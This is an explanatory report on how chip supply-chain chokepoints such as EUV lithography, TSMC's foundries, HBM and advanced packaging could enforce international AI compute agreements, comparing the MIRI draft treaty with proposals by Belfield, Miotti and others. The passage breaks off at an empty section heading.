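# Semiconductor chokepoints as enforcement points for international agreements on AI compute

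## How AI chips are made and what a compute agreement would control

A semiconductor chokepoint is a stage of chip production with so few suppliers that buyers have no alternative in the short run. AI depends on several such stages. Companies train and run AI systems on AI chips, also called accelerators, which specialise in the matrix arithmetic of AI and usually carry very fast memory in the same package. Only a few firms in a few countries can make these chips or the machines that produce them. Researchers have therefore proposed that governments use these firms to carry out an international agreement on AI, by counting new chips, capping their number or withholding them from states outside the agreement. No international agreement on AI chip production is in force, but individual states, above all the United States, use export controls to forbid firms to sell certain chips and machines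 to certain buyers.

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match them. The H100 came out in late 2022, and a chip with twice its performance counts as two. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI, puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch's January figure was a little above 15 million and that this hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts of power. By January, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and a newer chip, the B300, brought in most of it.

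### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B300 in California. According to Epoch data in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Nvidia's designs account for over 60 percent of the computing power of all AI chips, and designs by Google and Amazon, also American companies, account for most of the rest. The other designers Epoch tracks are AMD, an American firm, and Huawei, a Chinese one. Nvidia has no factory of its own to make the B300, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

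At the foundry, lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The foundry then etches the pattern, adds material and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and prints the finest patterns. As of 2026, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. The older method, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can approach EUV's results with immersion DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and produces more defective chips. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both sell immersion DUV machines.

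TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the B300 and nearly all other leading AI chips. TrendForce, a Taipei market-research firm, put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share for all of 2025 was 69.9 percent, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Both TSMC figures cover chips of every kind, including those that regulate power in servers, so they understate its share of AI chip production.

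In *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, an article for a Korean news site, 박 (2026) reports that TSMC earned 33 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from its 3-nanometre process and 28 percent from its 5-nanometre process. (The nanometre figures name generations of technology and no longer measure any one chip feature.) Chips for AI servers fill these lines, but Apple's phone processors also use advanced capacity. This mix could make inspection difficult, because an inspector in such a factory would see a great deal of business unrelated to AI.

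Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC, and both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean, so a buyer who leaves TSMC for either of them still deals with a firm in a supplier state, meaning a state with jurisdiction over a company at a chokepoint. The supplier states are chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. TSMC itself falls under more than one government because it also has factories in Arizona. The first has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. The second is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the Taipei Times.

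The logic die, the finished piece of silicon that does the computing, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms divide the HBM market: SK hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron at 18 percent, in rounded figures. A year earlier SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Counterpoint's research director expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The firms' ranking can change quickly, but South Korea and the United States remain the two governments with authority over them.

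Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory into one device. To make a B300 with CoWoS, TSMC's version, the packager sets two logic dies and eight HBM stacks on a thin connecting layer and mounts the assembly on a base. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also offer advanced packaging. Technicians test the dies on the wafer and test the device again after packaging, mainly with equipment from Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States. The tests remove defective parts, so the number of wafers doesn't give an exact number of working chips. Taiwan's packaging firms had output worth NT$178.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its testing firms NT$81.1 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *台灣半導體產值今年挑戰9.76兆元 估成長49.7%* (2026). These figures cover every kind of chip and are not shares of the world market.

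Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the chips into servers and racks and ship them to data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

### Why regulate chips and not algorithms or data

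Developers build AI systems with computing power (compute), data and algorithms, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of these. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour compute because it is a physical asset, so a state can place controls on it that others can check. A thief can copy an algorithm and leave the original in place, but a chip is in one place at a time, draws electricity and comes from a factory that somebody can visit. Harack and colleagues add that AI chips far outperform other hardware at AI work, so a state cannot easily make up for missing chips with ordinary processors.

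The main problem with this reasoning is that a fixed number of chips can train more capable models each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient annually. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A chip limit that prevents someone from training a dangerous system today may therefore fail to do so in five years.

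How much algorithmic progress weakens a chip agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. Better algorithms help everyone, and the actors with the most chips still tend to have the most capable systems. Governments that worry mainly about the most advanced systems at any given time can concentrate on the largest chip holders. If they worry about a particular ability, such as help with building a weapon, they must keep tightening the limit or monitor ever smaller collections of chips. Once a dangerous model exists, running it takes much less hardware than training it did. Scher and Thiergart point out that a personal laptop can already run small models.

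Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The United States has already had to rewrite these criteria once because the original ones were hard to make robust. Gaming processors are a borderline case, since violators might pool thousands of them, as cryptocurrency miners have done. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice such an effort.

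### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

In a study written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement between states that distrust each other should track the chips. An alternative would be to not monitor the factories and instead look for the data centres where the chips end up, since the largest AI data centres are too large to hide easily.

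Scher and Thiergart's argument starts from distributed training, in which developers spread one training run over several sites. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 H100s, a state might divide it among twenty sites of 5,000. They suppose for illustration that this costs 30 percent more, and think a government determined to cheat would accept the extra cost. A site of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, according to a 2023 estimate, so a state might not need to build new ones. The computing power chips deliver per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, and on that trend a site with the same computing power would need under 2.5 megawatts two years later. Liquid cooling might make some sites easier to detect, but some H100s can be cooled with air.

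These judgements about what a capable state could hide rest on estimates of power and cooling, not on a trial search. They also depend heavily on the assumption that distributed training works well at large scale. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the same pessimistic assumption so that their proposals still hold if it comes true. That seems right, because a regime that fails as soon as training spreads out would be a poor basis for a treaty. A hidden site of 5,000 H100s would also be small relative to the world stock, at one part in 4,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents.

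Scher and Thiergart also argue that searching data centres in general would be more intrusive than tracking AI chips. Most data centres do other work, and the two cite a figure from 2024 that AI used less than a fifth of data-centre electricity. AI's share has probably grown since, but a general search would still take inspectors into many buildings without AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. Since the inspectors would be looking for AI chips anyway, it is simpler to track the chips from the factory, before a state can buy and scatter them. The narrow supply chain makes this easier, because by Scher and Thiergart's count fewer than 20 factories make the silicon for AI chips.

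A factory count misses the chips that firms sold before it began. For these, Scher and Thiergart rely on owners' declarations and physical inspections, followed by cameras or location-reporting features to show that the chips have not moved. Smuggling at any later point would undo this work. They would eventually monitor both chips and data centres, but they accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies have less ability and less reason to deceive. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their study still recommends tracking chips first.

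### Counting, capping and withholding

Governments may want visibility (the ability to learn how many AI chips firms make and where they go), control (the ability to stop or limit those chips), or both. A government can have either one without the other. An inspector who watches every chip leave a packaging plant may have no power to stop production. A government that refuses export licences for lithography machines can limit a rival's future output without knowing how many chips the rival makes today.

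If the aim is only to know how many chips exist, the agreement needs accurate records and a way to check them. Outsiders now have to estimate. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from the company's reported revenue ($102.3 billion from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025) and estimates of prices and the mix of models. Any error in the estimated prices makes the chip count wrong too. Chip companies have the exact figures, and an agreement could require them to hand these over.

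A cap on chip production requires more of its members, who must agree on a total, divide it into quotas, and give somebody the authority to stop a factory when it reaches its quota. To withhold chips from non-members, sellers must know where each chip goes after the sale, through resellers and across borders. Even with perfect customs enforcement, a company in a non-member state could rent chips in a member's data centre unless the agreement restricted that as well.

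An agreement's aim also affects how much existing chips matter. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. If that growth continued and no chips wore out, factory records started today would cover about 70 percent of the stock after one year and about 91 percent after two. Under a strict cap on production, they would cover a smaller share. If production stopped altogether, the 20 million H100-equivalents already in use would remain the world's entire stock, and the records would cover none of them. The tighter the limit on new chips, the more an agreement therefore depends on declarations and inspections at data centres.

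### A treaty with rivals or a regime of suppliers

All of this could happen under two different political arrangements. In the first, a treaty that includes rivals such as the United States and China, each side lets the other inspect its factories and data centres. Harack and colleagues call this cooperative verification because the inspected state helps prove that it complies. Scher and Thiergart ask how Washington and Beijing could verify each other's conduct under such an arrangement.

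Allied supplier countries can restrict exports to a state without its consent, as they already do under export controls. The Netherlands, for example, can refuse to export an EUV machine. Scher and Thiergart concede that international cooperation might be unnecessary if such controls preserved an American lead and strong security kept others from stealing trained models. The US government could then regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that export controls might make a later treaty easier, because chips would be in fewer countries and fewer governments would need to take part.

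But a supplier regime gives its members little information about what an excluded state makes for itself. Members can use satellites and spies, which Harack and colleagues think are useful for seeing in broad terms how another state is investing in compute, but of limited use for learning what its computers do. An excluded state also has a strong incentive to build its own supply, as China is doing, and no obligation to admit inspectors when it succeeds.

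## What draft agreements require of chip production

Researchers have drafted treaties that would turn these ideas into legal duties, and one of them regulates chip factories in some detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI, where all four authors work, published the draft in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, and Article VI covers chip production.

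### The training limits behind Article VI

The draft controls chips to limit training. Article IV bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report it in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors and accept monitoring. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal.

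Inspectors can check training only if they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires each state to place any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a site it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers (989 × 16 for the H100), with each multiply-and-add step counted as two operations.

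Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the training ban's threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade monitoring within about a week but would take far longer to break the ban. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Those chips would be one part in 20,000 of the world's stock, so diverting even a small share of factory output could defeat the training limit.

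### Article VI, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the Technical Body to coordinate the monitoring of every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared site. Monitoring covers the factories that make HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and finally sale and delivery. It also covers factories that could make AI chips but don't, and key inputs such as EUV machines. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three factories support. Under their treaty, China's emerging supply chain would face the same monitoring as everyone else's.

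Under paragraph 2, a factory without workable monitoring must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body declares the monitoring arrangements acceptable. A government that refuses to admit inspectors would lose the factory's AI chip output, so delay would hurt the government more than the inspectors. Under paragraph 3, when a factory closes or switches to other products, the Technical Body oversees the change and, if satisfied, ends its monitoring.

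Paragraph 4 prohibits the sale or transfer of AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the transaction. Chip sales within or between member states have a presumption of approval. Article V also requires 14 days' notice and allows inspectors to watch the transfer. The notice periods could add up, since a chip may cross several borders between the foundry, the packaging plant and the server factory.

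No such presumption applies to equipment, even when the buyer and seller are in the same country. The Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, must approve each transfer by consensus after assessing the risk that the recipient will divert the machines or leave the agreement. The United States could therefore block the transfer of an EUV machine to SMIC, and China could block one to Intel.

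Paragraph 4 sets a presumption of denial on chips and equipment for states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as a reason to join, because members may make and own AI chips without fear that other states will act against them. The Technical Body's monitoring would also apply to outsiders who rented chips in a member's data centre.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 cover other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made on a 28-nanometre or newer process. This class includes the processors in phones and laptops. Members may trade these chips freely with each other, but sales to non-members need authorisation and tracking. The draft contains no presumption for or against such sales and does not address finished phones or computers containing the chips. Much of a non-member state's electronics trade could depend on the Technical Body.

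Paragraph 7 allows the Council to limit the total number of AI chips that members make each year. This is meant to prevent a state from stockpiling chips to shorten its breakout time, which is the time it would need after leaving the agreement to build what the agreement forbids. A limit should leave room to replace old chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. Under Article V, a broken or retired chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so a state could not claim replacements for chips it had secretly kept.

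The draft does not specify the size of the annual limit, how to divide it among countries, or whether to count chips or H100-equivalents. If the Council counted chips, computing power could still grow as manufacturers made each chip more powerful. Article VIII reduces this problem by restricting research into better AI chips.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no annual production cap. Like the MIRI draft, it requires a risk assessment before any equipment transfer, but it does not require the Council's consensus. An international agency would do the monitoring itself, whereas the Technical Body in the MIRI draft coordinates it. States could evidently adopt the tracking rules without the production cap or the veto over equipment transfers.

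### Why equipment faces stricter rules than chips

Scher and colleagues treat chips more leniently because an AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for many years. They worry especially about a state that joins the agreement, imports machines to build a chip industry and then leaves.

Article XV is supposed to prevent a departing state from keeping that industry. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. But the state may not cooperate, and it is harder to recover a lithography machine than to refuse to supply one. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

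The lenient rule for chips is harder to defend. Owners replace chips after a few years partly because better ones come out. If Article VIII froze chip design, today's chips would stay competitive until they broke, and a member could accumulate a large stock through approved purchases. The annual production limit could prevent this, but the draft leaves that limit to the Council.

Strict equipment rules also burden factories that comply. These factories need new machines from time to time, and two rival governments would have to agree on each one. The draft defines equipment to include lithography, etching, testing and packaging machines but does not mention spare parts. If the Council treated parts as equipment, a dispute between its members could gradually shut down a compliant factory.

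### Banning all new AI chips

Scher and colleagues suggest that states could ban new AI chips entirely if they could not monitor production or stop smuggling. Smugglers would then have no new chips to divert, but the world would also lose the chips' benefits in permitted uses. Inspectors would still have to confirm that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

A ban would spare inspectors from tracking each chip to its owner, but it would make the definition of an AI chip more contentious. Inspectors can add a borderline product to a tracking register at little cost to its maker. Classifying that product as an AI chip under a ban would end it, so makers of gaming processors would have a strong incentive to fight the decision.

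States could go further by destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They still prefer to keep chips in use, because they are optimistic about monitoring and are not sure the longer breakout time justifies losing the use of the chips. Their position is reasonable if Article VI works, but otherwise every year of permitted production puts more chips within reach of a government that might break the agreement.

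### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Another proposal builds on existing export controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models a Secure Chips Agreement on the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A state that later complied could buy chips again.

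Belfield would introduce the system in four phases. In the first, every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry that tracks the chip until it is destroyed. At a minimum, the registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These six could account for a large share of the market, but they don't include server makers such as Foxconn.

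Belfield's second phase adds a chain of custody, a documented record of who held each chip at every step. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible, so each company has a reason to check its buyers. The MIRI draft is less strict, since its registers include serial numbers only where they are available, and the Technical Body may demand custody records but does not have to. Belfield's third phase adds security features to the chips themselves, and in the fourth, members begin to withhold chips from states outside the AI agency.

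Auditors would check the registry through random visits. Belfield thinks they need not examine every chip, because a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many chips. Whether that is right depends on the size of run the agreement is meant to catch. If auditors try to locate *n* chips picked at random from the registry, and a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that they discover at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

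Belfield treats 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for the largest runs. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, such a run would occupy about 12,000 H100s for 100 days. If 12,000 chips were missing from a registry of 20 million H100s, auditors would need about 5,000 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The MIRI draft sets a limit one hundred times lower, which 1,000 missing chips could exceed in under two weeks. Random audits suit Belfield's threshold much better than MIRI's, because detecting a loss of 1,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 60,000 checks.

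Belfield does not propose a limit on total production, and the controls would apply to less than 1 percent of chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. The AI agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the export controls and fears of espionage. The members of this supplier regime could audit TSMC but would have no right to enter SMIC's factories, which the MIRI draft would open to inspection.

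Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, more efficient algorithms and independent chip industries, but replies that existing export controls already do so. That reply is persuasive for China but less so for large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which might object to a new condition on their purchases.

### Compute caps and registers

Other proposals focus much less on factories. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems whose development takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, and would negotiate later over independent inspections and an international agency. Chip production appears only in the preamble, as a subject for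 research, so inspectors would have no factory records to check a state's declarations against.

Miotti's treaty defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build a system above the lower threshold. The definition sets no time limit, so an ordinary gaming processor would qualify if it ran for long enough. The treaty counts 32-bit operations, whereas the MIRI draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher. Because of this difference, the two texts do not always ban the same training runs, even though both set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

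The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes an international institution, the ICGC, that would begin by collecting data on who owns and uses compute in its member states. The G7 countries would help found it, and any country could join. A later organisation might manage access to compute so that malicious or careless actors could not get enough to cause significant damage. *OHGOOD*, an online proposal, would have an international non-profit keep a register of AI chips and their owners. Such a register could help enforce any of the stricter agreements, but it would not give anyone the authority to stop a shipment.

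| Proposal | Counts | Caps | Inspects | Leaves to annexes or later talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New AI chips from fabrication to installation; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Training at 10²⁴ FLOP; annual chip production if the Council so decides | Factories, transfers and declared sites | Exact definitions of AI chips and their factories; full equipment list; factory monitoring methods |
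| Belfield | The most advanced AI chips, from fabrication to destruction | Exports to states that do not comply with the AI agency's safeguards | Suppliers and data centres, by random audit | Data-centre reporting rules |
| Miotti | Large concentrations of advanced hardware, as states report them | AI systems at 10²⁴ FLOP | Declared hardware sites | Protocol for independent inspections; the international agency |
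| Centre for Future Generations | Ownership and use of compute in member states | Nothing at first | Compute use, through data collection | Control over access to compute |

### Gaps in the MIRI draft

Article II of the MIRI draft describes AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI, includes other hardware that users can repurpose for it, and leaves the precise definition to an annex. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. For data centres, they avoid the problem by measuring a cluster's total computing power. That measure does not help an inspector in a foundry, where the dies are not yet part of any cluster.

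The inspector could look for the two features that Scher and colleagues mention, a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. But HBM joins the logic die only during packaging, so the inspector cannot use it to identify a wafer of AI chips. Matrix circuits are not conclusive either, because phone processors often have them in small AI accelerators. An annex could instead set a TPP limit for each chip, but manufacturers might then design products just below it.

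Article VI also lacks methods for monitoring factories, whereas Article VII lists options for data centres, such as cameras and power measurements. Article VI does not specify which records inspectors may see or how large an error in the chip count they may accept. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT likewise left the details of inspections to separate agreements between the IAEA and each country, which is a fair defence of an early draft. But paragraph 2 stops production wherever monitoring is inadequate, so the people who write the annex will in effect decide which factories may operate.

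Two of the trade rules also conflict. Members may freely exchange equipment for making non-AI chips, but the same lithography machine can print phone processors and AI chips. A company could import a machine for phone processors without the Council's approval and later use it to make AI chips. To prevent this, the Council could claim authority over every machine capable of making AI chips. It would then have to approve much of the equipment that advanced factories buy for any purpose.

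Small buyers are another problem because Article V lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, while Paragraph 1 is written as if every new chip ends up in one. Members need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of these loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every one but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for. But a smuggler could recruit 100 people or firms to buy ten H100s each. Each purchase would look legal, and together they would supply the 1,000 chips needed for a forbidden run of about 12 days.

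The draft must also accommodate Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes formal membership difficult. Paragraph 4 sets a presumption of denying chips and equipment to entities outside member states. A literal reading could cut TSMC off from new machines if Taiwan did not join. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does under the NPT without being a party. Article VI would still need an explicit rule treating Taiwan as a member for trade purposes.

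### Political will

Scher and colleagues state that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and judge that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They sketch a hypothetical, gradual path. The two governments would first track chips within their own borders and make limited declarations, then exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and data centres. They would negotiate the monitoring of chip production only in the third stage.

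MIRI repeated in May 2026 that it did not expect governments to adopt the draft in one step, but argued that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could quickly change their position. For now, Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips and keep advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries. They warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely the supply-chain bottlenecks that Article VI depends on are to loosen.

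## Which production stages allow counting and which allow capping

Article VI of the MIRI draft covers nearly every stage of chip production. Governments with fewer inspectors or less political support than that requires would have to choose where to begin, and the best stage for counting AI chips may not be the best for limiting them. Most proposals concentrate on counting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their enforcement. Six would track chip production, but only two, including the MIRI draft, would cap it.

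### Six tests for a stage

A production stage is useful for enforcement if it meets four conditions. It has few suppliers, so inspectors have few sites to visit and buyers have no other source. Inspectors can tell AI chips from other chips at that stage and count them. If governments cut production there, the supply of AI chips falls soon afterwards and other industries suffer little. Few AI chips bypass the stage, whether through an unusual design or because a factory outside the agreement does the same work.

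No stage passes all six tests. Lithography has the fewest suppliers because only ASML makes EUV machines, but those machines print phone processors as well as AI chips. At the other end of the supply chain, AI servers are easy to distinguish from phones, but many companies can assemble them. Foundries need the closest examination because they make the logic die that every AI chip contains.

### What inspectors could learn at a foundry

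A foundry's order book lists each customer's wafer orders, including the process, quantity and delivery date. Inspectors could use it to forecast AI chip output months ahead. They could not rely on customer names alone to identify a chip's designer, because some designers work through partners. According to Epoch AI, Google develops its AI chips with Broadcom, and Amazon has help from Marvell and Alchip. Most orders also have nothing to do with AI. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia will provide 22 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2026 and Apple 18 percent. Inspectors who could read every order would also learn Apple's production plans before Apple's competitors did.

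When a design is finished, the customer sends the foundry a file with the exact layout of every layer. An engineer with access to this file could measure the die, find its matrix circuits and check for HBM connections, which would help to identify an AI die before any HBM is attached. But the layout is among a designer's most valuable secrets, and few companies would let a foreign inspector open it. The foundry could instead certify a few facts about each design, and inspectors could check them on a sample of wafers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar check, in which inspectors examine chips midway through production to confirm that they contain agreed control features.

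The layout then goes onto masks, the plates whose patterns a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of them, and a set made for one design cannot print another. Inspectors could therefore register each set and classify the chip it prints just once. They could then identify any wafer by the masks the factory used on it, although they would still have to look for unregistered sets.

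Factories usually move wafers in lots of 25, and their production logs record when each lot starts and which machines it passes through. Fabrication begins about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, so inspectors who read the log would have almost four months' notice.

A count of wafers is exact, but a count of chips derived from it is not. The number of chips is

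N = W × D × Y ÷ k,

where W is the number of wafers, D the number of dies that fit on each, Y the fraction that work and k the number of dies in each chip. About 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on a standard wafer. The H100 has one die and the B300 has two.

Small errors in Y, the fraction of dies that work, can greatly change the count. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent, or roughly 400,000, of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that went into 2025's chips on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. If all of these had carried H100-sized dies, an error of five percentage points in Y would change the count of working dies by 1.2 million. Inspectors would therefore need the test results for each wafer as well as the number of wafers.

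Estimates from outside the industry differ even on the number of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* gives a projection of 688,000 wafers for all AI processors that year. Nvidia's 77 percent would be about 530,000, more than Epoch's figure for all four designers together, so differences in coverage probably don't explain the gap. Outsiders could settle the question with TSMC's own log, but not with its published accounts, because its high-performance computing category includes processors for PCs and game consoles.

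The log also has to be complete. If 70 percent of the dies work, one lot of 25 wafers gives about 1,000 H100 dies, which once packaged would be enough for a training run that the MIRI draft forbids. Nobody would notice one lot missing from monthly totals as large as TSMC's. On its 3-nanometre process alone, TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026).

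Wasil and colleagues also propose a method that needs no commercial records. Inspectors would calculate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This could expose a factory that greatly understated its capacity, but at a large foundry the maximum is too high to help much in estimating AI chip output. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could in principle print more than 9 million H100-sized dies a month, including defective ones.

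### Why phones complicate a cap on wafers

If governments capped the total number of wafers made on advanced processes, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the wafers that remained. The four large AI designers used about 12 percent of these wafers in 2025, so governments would have to cut total production by about 88 percent to guarantee that the four got no more than before. In general, if AI chips use a share *a* of the wafers, a cap on the total guarantees a fall in AI output only if it removes more than 1 − *a* of them.

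AI companies are already taking over capacity from phone makers. When TSMC began selling 3-nanometre chips in 2023, demand came mainly from phones and PCs, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The firm now expects AI chips to take about 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, partly because weak phone sales free wafers for AI, The Decoder reports. If that projection is right, phone makers might bear the first losses from a cap on total 3-nanometre output, but a cut of more than about 14 percent would also affect AI chips.

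Governments could instead cap a process that phone makers don't use, but they would soon have to choose another one. SemiAnalysis expects phones to skip TSMC's coming A16 process, which suits high-performance chips, but projects that Apple will take 67 percent of its successor, A14. TSMC runs its 2-nanometre process at several factories in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. TrendForce reports that demand for this process comes from phones, AI and other high-performance chips, and that capacity could approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

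A cap on wafers for registered AI designs would not restrict phone makers, and might leave them more capacity. It would depend on the mask register and on an agreed definition of an AI chip. Governments would also need to convert wafer counts into H100-equivalents for each design, because a newer design can get more computing power from the same wafer.

### Memory and packaging

The overlap with phones nearly disappears at HBM and advanced packaging. In 2025 the same four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, according to Epoch. Other AI chips probably account for part of the remainder, so a cap at either stage would affect few unrelated products. A cap on HBM could even help makers of phones and PCs. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, The Decoder reports, so a factory that made one gigabyte less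 HBM could make about three gigabytes more ordinary memory.

Inspectors can count HBM stacks as they leave a memory plant and finished devices as they leave a packaging plant. Stack counts measure computing power less precisely than device counts, because different AI chips use different numbers and sizes of stacks. A packaged device has a known design and performance, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about defects, which the final test resolves.

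Some chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS. The American company Cerebras makes an AI processor the size of a whole wafer, which keeps its working memory on the silicon. Gaming processors use cheaper graphics memory and ordinary packaging. These products have a small share of AI computing power today, but a strict cap on HBM would encourage companies to develop more of them. Only controls at the foundry or further upstream would cover such chips.

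### Machines, designers and server makers

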